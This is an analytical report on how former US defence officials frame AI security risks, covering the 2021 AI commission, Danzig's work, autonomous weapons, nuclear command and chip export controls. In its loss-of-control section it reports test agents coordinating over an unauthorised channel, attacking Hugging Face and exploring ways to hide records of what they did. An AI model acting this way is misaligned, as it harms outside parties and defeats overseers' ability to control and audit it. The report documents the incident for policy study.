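# How former defence and intelligence officials describe the national security risks of AI, and how policy debate receives them

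## Who the officials are, and what counts as hawkish or mainstream

Retired generals, former intelligence chiefs, service secretaries and White House security advisers regularly take part in the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI). They write to Congress, file briefs in court, sit on government commissions and lend their names to books. Some fear that China will overtake the United States, and others that criminals or hostile states will use AI to attack banks and hospitals. Some worry that AI systems will slip out of human control, or that the US government will use the technology against its own citizens. Commentators tend to call these officials hawks or alarmists, but neither word covers the range of their warnings.

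### Who they are and why people listen

The term "former official" covers anyone who once held a senior defence, intelligence, diplomatic or White House security post and now speaks as a private person. Unlike serving officials, who represent the administration's policy and can rarely contradict it, former officials are free to disagree, but their statements don't commit the government to anything. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that respondents to the think tank's survey on AI ranged from former under secretaries to retired generals and admirals.

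These speakers present their experience first. *Pentagon’s AI battle*, a Fox News opinion piece on military AI, opens with its author's decades inside the Pentagon (the US defence department), watching precision munitions and satellites change warfare, before turning to AI. Retirement does little to weaken this authority. In an article for War on the Rocks, a researcher on public trust in the military cites the historian Richard Kohn, who compares retired senior officers to "princes of the church" because they represent the profession as fully as those still in uniform.

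A former intelligence director has read assessments that the public has not and is not allowed to repeat them, so listeners have to guess how much of a warning rests on them. That guess deserves some caution when the warning is about AI, because access usually ends with the job and private companies build the most advanced systems. Someone who left government ten years ago may know less about today's technology than a junior engineer at one of those companies.

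Former officials also have a reputation for sobriety, which polls partly support. In June 2026, 61% of Americans told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, second only to small business at 67%. Maese reports in *Majorities Across Parties Trust Veterans as Elected Leaders* that the figure for veterans was 70%, and that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans would trust a person with military experience in elected office. Confidence in the military as an institution splits more sharply by party, and with Donald Trump as president, Gallup found it 46 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

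This kind of trust does not easily change people's minds. Researchers writing for Good Authority found that retired generals' partisan statements shifted few political attitudes, although roughly 60% of the public thought that retired officers' views reflected those of people on active duty. Contributors to Lawfare attribute the weak effect to the fact that most people hear such statements through partisan media, whose audiences have already made up their minds. AI may be a partial exception if opinion on it is less settled, but these experiments tested partisan speech, not warnings about a technology.

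*Speaking Out* (2023), a survey of retired flag officers, found broad agreement that a norm against partisan speech exists and is necessary, but considerable disagreement about when it applies. Warnings about AI mostly don't conflict with that norm unless they become criticism of a sitting administration. Some of the same people also speak out on other issues. Kime (2026) reported in *McChrystal, Hayden join other flag officers to promote trust in American elections* that seven retired generals and admirals urged voters in September 2026 to trust the election process. One of them, the former CIA director Michael Hayden, had signed a letter about AI six months earlier. Some former officials also earn money from defence or technology firms, and critics hold this against them.

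### The channels

Commissions carry the most formal weight. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it and the president, and such a body has staff, time and a direct route into legislation. Congressional committees also call former officials as witnesses. Members of both parties can press them and the exchange is transcribed, so testimony is often a better guide than a speech to what someone will defend when challenged.

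In March 2026, over 30 former defence officials and technology policy figures sent Congress an open letter about the Pentagon's move to label Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, a "supply chain risk". Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs' guardrails from government overreach* (2026) lists Hayden and the former navy secretaries Richard Danzig and Carlos Del Toro among the signers. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics* also names the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union. The letter could include only what everyone in this varied group accepted, so a signature reveals little about each person's reasons for signing.

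The same dispute produced amicus ("friend of the court") briefs, which are arguments that people outside a lawsuit submit to the judges. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes one from nearly two dozen former senior military figures, who argued among other things that the Pentagon's action could cause the armed forces to lose access to the best technology. In April former senior national security officials filed another in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). They argued that the Pentagon had not followed the statutes on supply-chain risk, and that the Constitution bars the government from punishing a company for its beliefs about dangerous uses of its product. A brief has to address a legal question, so its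 claims are narrower than a letter's and easier to check.

Book endorsements require the least of former officials, who vouch for someone else's argument in a sentence or two. Readers cannot tell how much of that argument the endorser agrees with.

### Five dangers

A few terms come up in all the cases. An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build them. An agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as writing and running code, instead of only answering questions. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several of the warnings are about what happens if someone builds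 it.

The oldest worry among security officials is that a rival will gain the advantage. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 press investigation that described a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI capacity. Ukrainian intelligence believes that a Russian drone now in use has already benefited. Officials who put this danger first usually want the United States to build faster and to keep advanced chips from China through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring technology abroad.

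Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In a November 2026 letter to the director of national intelligence, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) pointed to PHP, software that runs on millions of websites. AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in it, and governments and companies took sites offline to repair them. The senators worried that attackers can use AI to find and exploit such a flaw quickly, while testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months.

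Loss of control, which needs no human attacker, means AI systems acting against human intentions in a way that people cannot stop or reverse. The incident that lawmakers cited most in September 2026 involved roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing internally and intended to keep isolated from one another. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform. Outside reviewers also found agents exploring ways to hide records of what they had done. The lawmakers called such incidents "warning shots", which seems about right because the agents went well outside their limits, but nothing suggests that people had lost the power to shut them down.

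Armed forces can also start or escalate a war by mistake because a machine was wrong or too fast. In July 2026 Google briefly released a tool that let anyone generate fake satellite images. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that within a day, fabricated pictures of fires on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, were circulating. A fake image of a missile base on alert could reach a commander who has ten minutes to decide. Much of this concern is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, warning systems and communication links that a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and order their use.

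The last danger is surveillance by the officials' own governments. Governments can already buy or collect vast amounts of data about their citizens, and people have been protected partly because nobody had time to read it all. A model can process all of it, so an agency could use one to combine location records, purchases and social media posts into a file on every person who attended a protest. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance. The company refused to drop that limit and another on fully autonomous weapons, which started the dispute that led to the March letter.

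Many people hold several of these fears at once. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, co-wrote the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. There he urges the government to reorganise around "a new logic of competition", but also warns that experts cannot agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. The Fox News piece rejects both domestic surveillance and machines that kill without a human decision, and is equally firm that no company should hold a veto over national defence. It is therefore more useful to ask which danger a given statement puts first than which camp the person making it belongs to.

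### Framing and securitisation

Scholars call that choice framing, which means deciding which danger, cause and remedy to put first when describing a problem. The PHP flaws can be described as a problem of foreign hackers, which calls for deterrence, or of neglected software, which calls for maintenance. Both descriptions can be true, but the frame determines which remedy gets funded.

Securitisation is a stronger form of the same thing. The idea comes from researchers associated with the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, above all Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who set it out in a 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes it, a speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, often the state, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for measures that normal politics would not allow. An audience, whether the public or other elites,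 then accepts or refuses. Until it accepts, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". In the standard illustration, road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorism, yet societies treat accidents as routine, while terrorism since 2001 has justified mass surveillance and wars.

The September 2026 debate over slowing AI development is one example. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. On 23 September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital official, answered that "unilateral disarmament" would be the wrong approach, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Stanley presented China as a threat to American dominance. Trump already agreed, having argued that restrictions would help China. But ten House members from both parties had asked for new AI safeguards the week before, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill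 to pause advanced development the day Stanley spoke.

The example fits the theory imperfectly, since leaving companies free of new rules is hardly an emergency power. But like the classic cases, it closes off debate. If slowing down equals disarmament, nobody needs to discuss what to slow, how much, or for how long. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which policy choices with several legitimate answers become binary questions of national survival. In a milder version, which *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) calls risk-based, the speaker names no enemy and asks for precautions within ordinary regulation.

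Securitisation theory describes how a claim gains power, not whether the claim is true, so calling a warning a securitising move does not rebut it. Some critics of the theory argue that climate change, for example, should be securitised because nothing less will mobilise the resources needed.

### Where the word "hawk" fits

A hawk favours confrontation with a rival state and gives priority to military or technological advantage, while a dove prefers negotiation and restraint. These terms suit the first danger, where the argument is about how hard to compete with China. As an extreme case, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells raise the possibility of one state striking another's data centres to stop it from gaining an unbeatable lead.

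Concern about misuse is only partly hawkish. If the attackers work for a foreign government, a hawk will want to retaliate. But the senators who wrote about PHP mostly wanted standards, faster patching and better defensive tools for banks, hospitals and small businesses, none of which is hawkish. People who fear loss of control often favour slowing down and some form of agreement with Beijing, because a rival's accident could harm everyone. Those who fear accidental war also tend to favour restraint, though an officer can want a larger nuclear arsenal and still insist that only humans may order its use.

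The hawkish-to-mainstream scale does not cover abuse by one's own government, which concerns the power of the state over its citizens. A person's view of China predicts little about their view of such abuse.

### Four tests of "mainstream"

A position can be both hawkish and mainstream, as Stanley's arguably is. There is no agreed measure of when a warning about AI counts as mainstream, so this report uses its own four tests, listed below, to compare the cases. The tests apply only to claims, not to the people who make them.

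1. **Do signers or sponsors come from both parties?** Three Republicans and seven Democrats signed the House letter of September 2026, which passes. One retired senator from the other party would be thin evidence.

2. **Has the claim entered law or official policy?** In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It left out a proposal from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The first claim is therefore further along than the second, and a committee vote is still some way short of a law.

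3. **Do serving officials make the same claim?** Stanley's remarks show that the fear of losing to China passes easily. Silence counts for less, because serving officials may share a worry that their superiors do not want to hear.

4. **Do opponents answer the substance?** When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the department's top research and technology official called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. That is dismissal. Trump did both within the same month: he called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy", and he also argued that existing law already gives the government enough authority over AI companies, which is a point that someone can check and dispute.

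The second test deserves the most weight, because politicians risk more by putting a claim into law than people do by signing a letter. A claim that passes all four tests is mainstream on any reasonable reading. One that passes two is contested, and it helps to know which two. A speaker's own description of a claim as mainstream does not count. The March letter says its limits on weapons and surveillance "are not fringe positions", and supports this by citing the Geneva Conventions and the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Those reasons may be good, but a legal argument for a limit is not evidence that both parties, the law and the Pentagon accept it.

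## Two early statements: Richard Danzig in 2018 and the US commission on AI in 2021

Much of what former officials argue about AI today already appears in two documents from before ChatGPT. The first is *Technology Roulette* (2018) by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig feared that the US military would lose control of its own inventions. The second is the March 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress set up, with former Google head Eric Schmidt as chair and former deputy defence secretary Robert Work as vice chair. The commissioners feared that the military would adopt AI too late. Both documents called for talks with Russia and China.

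### Why superiority may not bring security

Danzig accepts the US military's policy of seeking technological superiority over every possible opponent, which it pursues largely to deter attack. But deterrence, he writes, "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence", because it works only on people who are deciding whether to attack.

The new technologies are complex, opaque, novel and interactive, and Danzig argues from the record of nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks that such technologies go wrong in several ways. Some failures are accidents. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which combines an interview with Danzig and cases from other sources, recalls the Castle Bravo nuclear test, which had a higher yield than estimated and contaminated more than 600 people with fallout. Others are what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise when systems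 interact in ways that nobody designed. An enemy might also sabotage an AI system, for example by corrupting the data from which it learns. Armed forces are badly placed to catch these problems early. Makers of self-driving cars can test on public roads, but no military exercise reproduces what an enemy will do, so some errors will first show up in battle.

Danzig also argues that rivals nearly always acquire a new military technology soon after it appears, and that many of them spend less on safety. Each American advance therefore tends to give dangerous tools to less careful users. Their accidents can reach the United States, because an escaped pathogen or computer virus can cross borders, and a faulty warning system in a foreign command centre could start a war. He concludes that the United States should expect progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

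Danzig concedes that nobody can estimate these risks reliably, so he can't show that they outweigh the attacks that superiority prevents. Someone who thinks China would attack a weaker United States can accept his whole argument and still want to race. He also uses "loss of control" to cover any technology that does serious harm its owners did not intend, not only AI systems that people cannot stop.

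### Doubts about the human in the loop

Danzig saw "little and declining benefit" in keeping a "human in the loop", the common reassurance that a person will always make the final decision. Commanders and pilots now see most of a battle through screens, and if the machine supplies all the information, the person approving its advice is not an independent check. Breaking Defense gives the example of an AI system that blames Russia for a cyberattack on the American power grid when North Korea was responsible. A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but would be considering the wrong country.

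Real accidents give Danzig's argument mixed support. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down a British jet and killed both crew members, because the computer misidentified the aircraft and the operators did not override it in time. The army ordered its batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and switched it back on, and a US Navy pilot died. These deaths support Danzig well. The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed 228 people, is more ambiguous. A sensor fault made the autopilot disconnect, and the pilot then stalled the aircraft, which the normal computerised safeguards would have prevented. People and machines both failed, but the crash also supports leaving more of the safeguards to the machine.

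Danzig cited 1914 as an example of failure on the largest scale. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without also attacking France, the generals answered that changing the mobilisation plan would throw the army into chaos. Humans made every decision that August, but existing plans had left them few options.

### What Danzig asked of militaries

Danzig wanted the Pentagon to assume that accidents would happen and to move some of its planning effort from enemy attacks to mistakes. He also wanted designers to build in ways to limit failures and recover from them, because computer networks had shown that safety is expensive to add once everyone depends on a technology. One option is a built-in off switch. Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, was set to shut down after a certain time.

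Danzig's hardest request was to help opponents avoid accidents too, through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. He cited nuclear arms control as evidence that this can work. In the 1960s many experts expected dozens of nuclear powers, and there are nine. Arms control doesn't fully explain the difference, but the comparison counts against the idea that rivals never cooperate on dangerous weapons.

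Danzig also reprinted a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, used before starting new programmes. Its questions include how soon a major competitor could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if it leaked, and how foreign intelligence might misread the programme. Matheny later joined the fifteen-member AI commission.

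### The commission's case for speed

The commissioners approved their report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), and submitted it on 1 March 2021. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, they wrote that American technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War, and that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. They concluded that the US government was neither organising nor investing to win.

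Most of the remedies were about money, people and organisation:

- The armed forces should be "AI-ready" by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure, trained staff and faster purchasing.
- Federal spending on non-defence AI research should double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.
- The country should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and rebuild its ability to make them at home.
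- A new council under the vice president should run technology strategy, and a new academy should train technologists for government.

The commissioners called a $40 billion investment in AI research a "modest down payment", VentureBeat reported, and envisaged hundreds of billions in federal spending. They also wanted privacy protections, audits and a right of redress for people affected by the government's use of AI. So they recognised the danger of surveillance by one's own government, but put much more emphasis on losing to China.

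### Autonomous weapons and the lives they might save

The commissioners rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of the report, they argued that states had failed to agree on a definition since UN talks began in 2014, and that nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside a rival's weapons, which states were unlikely to allow. They thought promises from Russia and China would probably be "empty ones", so a treaty would mostly restrain the countries that keep their word. This last objection depends on the lack of verification, since inspections would expose a false promise. The commissioners seem to have recognised this, because they recommended research into verification and left room for later limits on specific weapons.

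The commission held that a human must authorise an attack but need not approve every step after that. A weapon operating for a long time in a city might need frequent new approval, while one under water or in space might need less. It argued that requiring a person to approve every step could push commanders towards unguided weapons that do more harm to bystanders.

In January 2021 Work said that he expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do, and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis", as Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*. The commissioners called misidentified targets the leading cause of unintended attacks in combat. The argument is that if AI recognises targets better than soldiers do, using it will save civilians and friendly troops who would otherwise die. In Breaking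 Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019), Work accused the coalition seeking a ban of accepting those deaths to prevent a weapon that did not exist and might never exist.

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, replied that it wanted a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force, which would in effect prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Work thought the wording would also cover tools that help analysts, gunners and pilots find the enemy. Much of the dispute is about that wording. A treaty limited to what Wareham described would keep most of the benefit Work described, because that benefit comes from identifying targets better, not from removing human control.

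Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also favours a ban, objected for a different reason. He agreed with Work that robot tanks and fighter jets were not the main danger, but worried that terrorists or brutal regimes could use cheap swarming drones for mass slaughter. Russell said Work had proposed nothing to prevent that. The commission did later recommend research on stopping such weapons from spreading, but admitted that home-made ones would be particularly hard to control.

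The claim about civilians is also weaker for the weapons that a ban would cover. A contributor to Just Security pointed out that someone who launches an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, which makes the risk to civilians hard to predict. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) adds that modern AI systems learn their behaviour in training and can act unpredictably in conditions unlike those they trained on. A good score on a test range is therefore weak evidence of how a weapon will behave in an unfamiliar city. Work called the idea a hypothesis, and a duty to test it is much easier to defend than a claim that it's true.

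### Who may order a nuclear strike

The commissioners wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They admitted that nobody could verify such pledges, but argued that a country has less reason to automate its own launch system if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs.

A footnote in NSCAI's online summary of the chapter supports using AI in early warning, launch detection and the combining of sensor data. Danzig's doubt about the human in the loop applies here, because a president who alone can order a strike still relies on the warning system's reports. Robert Work raised a similar worry in 2019, when he was more alarmed by the prospect of software in a Chinese command centre predicting an imminent American attack than by any single robot weapon. NTI (2025), a non-profit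 group that works to reduce nuclear danger, later reported a similar concern among its advisers, that a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough. The footnote does suggest that AI could remove false alarms by checking one sensor against another, which is plausible. But the public pledge would only stop machines from launching weapons, not from giving misleading information to the person who can order a launch.

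### From report to law

The recommendations were not binding, so the commissioners sent Congress advice as they went along and drafted legislative text. Congress put some of their proposals into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report appeared. Representatives Jim Langevin, a Democrat, and Elise Stefanik, a Republican, had led the effort to create the commission, and MeriTalk reported that they hoped to add more of its proposals the following year. According to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, most successful federal AI legislation still passes as part of this annual act.

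A section of the next year's act required the Pentagon to report on the commission's recommendations, what it was doing about them and the funding for each activity, but did not require it to accept them (AGORA, *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*). House members broadly supported the proposals for recruiting and training AI experts (Doubleday, 2021, *Lawmakers coalesce around AI commission recommendations on talent, education*), which were probably the least controversial items in the commission's report.

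The larger requests moved more slowly. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still calling on Congress to reach the $32 billion. The nuclear pledge made more progress. The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop, and language the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in July 2026 would write a similar limit into law.

### What critics objected to

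The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says the commission opened none of its plenary or working group meetings to the public during its first year. EPIC sued in 2019. A federal court ruled in December 2019 that the commission had to release records on request, and in June 2020 that it had to hold open meetings, as a contributor to Lawfare explained. The parties settled in July 2021.

The commissioners replied in the preface to NSCAI's report that they had held five public sessions totalling about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told Congress in *Joint Written Testimony* that they had worked transparently for two years. That claim is hard to reconcile with the commission's first year, and EPIC (2021) credits the rulings with forcing it to meet in public.

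Arms control experts outside the commission influenced its final report. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a November 2020 discussion at which they urged the commission's representatives to insist on human control of nuclear decisions and to raise the risks with Russia and China. All their proposals appeared in the final report in some form.

A second complaint was that the members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies stood to gain from more government spending on AI. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology and war, questioned in an interview with Tech Policy Press whether AI was the key to American power and whether militarism makes a country safer. When the commission closed, Schmidt paid for a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which EPIC called a privatised version of the commission.

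The commissioners described themselves as a diverse group, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, that had reached bipartisan consensus. That addresses a charge of partisanship, but not one of self-interest. Executives on the commission who would profit from more spending may still have been right that the country needed it, but their interest was a good reason to let the public watch them deliberate.

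Others objected to the language of a race. Klare found a "distinct Cold War character" in the draft, and a critic in East Asia Forum (2021) accused the commission of copying an expensive and flawed strategy. Wareham said the commission's focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investment would only encourage arms races. The commissioners argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks without AI was "an invitation to disaster", and they had also recommended talks with China and Russia.

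The commissioners' language resembles a securitising move, because they warned that American predominance was under threat and that there was no time for "incremental toggles" to budgets. But they asked for ordinary legislation and legal safeguards, so their proposals were exceptional mainly in scale.

### How mainstream each position was

The commission's central claim, that the United States must move faster to stay ahead of China, passes all four tests. Both parties backed it, parts of the programme became law, and serving officials make the same claim today. Critics such as Klare and Wareham disputed its reasoning instead of dismissing it. The commission's opposition to a weapons ban was already government policy, but thirty countries wanted a ban in January 2021, by the campaign's count.

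Danzig's position is harder to place because he wrote alone, which makes the test of support from both parties hard to apply. Matheny was using his checklist while in office, and officials from IARPA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, joined the panel when CNAS launched the report, though taking part does not show that they agreed with it. The defence act passed in December 2025 set up a Pentagon committee to study where AI is heading and what risks it brings, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). This partly meets Danzig's wish for more attention to risk, but the committee covers the Pentagon's own policy, not joint planning with rivals.

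The commission judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could keep American weapons safe and reliable, which Danzig doubted. It agreed with him that rivals' weapons might not be safe or reliable, and that their failures could escalate a conflict. His view of the risk is therefore contested. His main remedy, joint safety work with opponents, was further from the mainstream, although the commission adopted a modest version of it.

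### What has changed since

In 2018, AI made mistakes like confusing a baseball bat with a toothbrush, and Breaking Defense treated a military system turning on its owners as an extreme case. Companies have since built agents that act on their own for long stretches. When hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on another company in 2026, the cause was neither outside sabotage nor the failure of a single part. Danzig's category of emergent effects fits that incident better than it fits any of the examples people gave for it in 2018.

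Danzig has also shifted his emphasis. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he calls AI "vastly transformative". The interview also discusses how the Pentagon's rigid structure gives too little weight to AI and cyber operations, a complaint close to the commission's. Danzig nevertheless signed the March 2026 letter criticising the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

The commissioners wrote before ChatGPT, and their 2025 deadline has passed. They described AI-enabled attacks as limited so far, the "tip of the iceberg". Five years later, senators worried that AI was finding software flaws faster than anyone could repair them. The report's summary does not mention superintelligence, though Schmidt later co-wrote a proposal for deterring states from racing to build it. The summary treats technology companies as a source of talent and tools for the government, and does not discuss suppliers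 that refuse to let the armed forces use their products in certain ways, as Anthropic did in 2026.

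## Chip export controls and the race with China

The 2021 commission wanted the United States to keep its lead over China in advanced chips. That partly means building better chips, but many former officials now concentrate on keeping the best American ones out of China. They describe a race that one side will win, so "hawk" fits them better than it fits most others who warn about AI.

### How the controls work

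A company that wants to sell a controlled product abroad needs a licence from the US Commerce Department. Since 2022 the rule has covered powerful AI chips going to Chinese companies, whether in China or elsewhere. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Separate rules restrict chipmaking machines. Since 2019 the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep China from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

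The controls target computing power because China already has most of the other things AI developers need, including good engineers, data and electricity. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. Some of the machines required come only from Dutch and Japanese firms. Chips are also physical objects that officials can stop at a border.

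In *AI and the American Dream*, David Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council, told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He said Huawei would probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

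Matt Pottinger (2026), deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had already told a House committee about the 17-fold forecast in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*. The forecast came from the former official Chris McGuire, so the two testimonies aren't independent evidence for it. Pottinger also quoted Chinese developers, including Lin Junyang of Alibaba, who put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at 20% at most, because of the shortage of compute. Such admissions are better evidence than an American estimate, although Chinese firms that want subsidies or permission to import chips have their own reasons to complain.

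### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay just inside the earlier limits. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion write-down, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*. The administration reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said resuming sales was part of negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China* (2025).

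In December 2025 Trump also allowed sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* lists the conditions that followed in January 2026. An outside laboratory had to check the chips, China could receive at most half as many as American customers bought, and buyers could not use them for military purposes. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, stayed off limits.

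By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies, accounted for 225,000 of them. None of the approved chips had shipped by then. Feith suspected that Beijing was partly responsible, either because it wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei or because it was holding out for Blackwell chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

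Chinese companies also found ways around the rules. They could use restricted chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. From May 2025 their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwell chips, because the administration had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule without formally replacing it. The Commerce Department said on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence, and issued a rule on rented computing in November.

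### The letters and the testimony

On 28 July 2025, two weeks after the H20 reversal, twenty people sent Lutnick a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published. The signatories included Pottinger, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, and two former deputy assistant secretaries of defence. They argued that the H20 was far from obsolete, because it outperformed the restricted H100 at inference, the work of running a trained model to produce answers. They also said that each H20 used components and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American buyers, and they expected the Chinese army to use the H20 whoever bought it first.

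The letter ends: "This is not a question of trade. It is a question of national security." This is a fairly pure example of securitisation, since Lutnick had treated chips as something to bargain with and the signers wanted them excluded from bargaining. The argument about scarce supply may have influenced policy a little, since the H200 rule required Nvidia to certify that American customers had enough chips.

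Pottinger testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 January 2026, the day after the H200 rule came out. He asked members to imagine a debate over selling China the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet, and said the H200 would help China with nuclear weapons, cyberwarfare, drones and surveillance. The comparison overstates the case, because AI chips, unlike submarine engines, have many uses, most of them civilian. But that range of uses also worries officials, because a seller can't tell how the buyer will use the chips.

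Jon Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*, asked the same committee for much the same controls. Finer, who held Pottinger's old job under Biden, credited the first Trump administration with starting the policy. He wanted Congress to reject any Chinese attempt to win concessions on export controls in trade talks. He said he was not calling for "wholesale decoupling", and his tone was cooler than Pottinger's.

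The most detailed request came on 17 June 2026, when FDD Action, an advocacy group close to the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, organised a letter to the leaders of both parties in Congress. In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), 22 signers called America's lead in AI "real but fragile" and asked for five additions to the annual defence bill:

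- Congress should review exports of advanced AI chips as it reviews foreign arms sales.
- Chinese-affiliated companies should lose remote access to advanced American chips, and cloud providers should have to check who their customers are.
- Chipmakers should have to verify where their advanced chips are and report suspected diversion.
- Allies should match American limits on deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older type with which China still makes capable chips.
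- The government should punish distillation attacks, in which someone sends an American model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a copy.

Most of the signers worked at think tanks, though at least six had held government or military posts, including Feith, McGuire and the retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery. Seven had also signed the letter of July 2025. The campaign is persistent, but a fairly small group runs it.

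### What became of the five requests

Three bills covered most of the list: the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, the Chip Security Act on tracking, and the Match Act on chipmaking machines. The House passed its defence bill in July without comparable provisions. The Senate's version stalled the same month when Democrats refused to begin debate, citing the war with Iran and the cost, as MeriTalk reported in *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

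On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to advanced chips. Negotiators softened the Match Act, so foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a ban. Eastland mentions no measure against distillation. Congress still has to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

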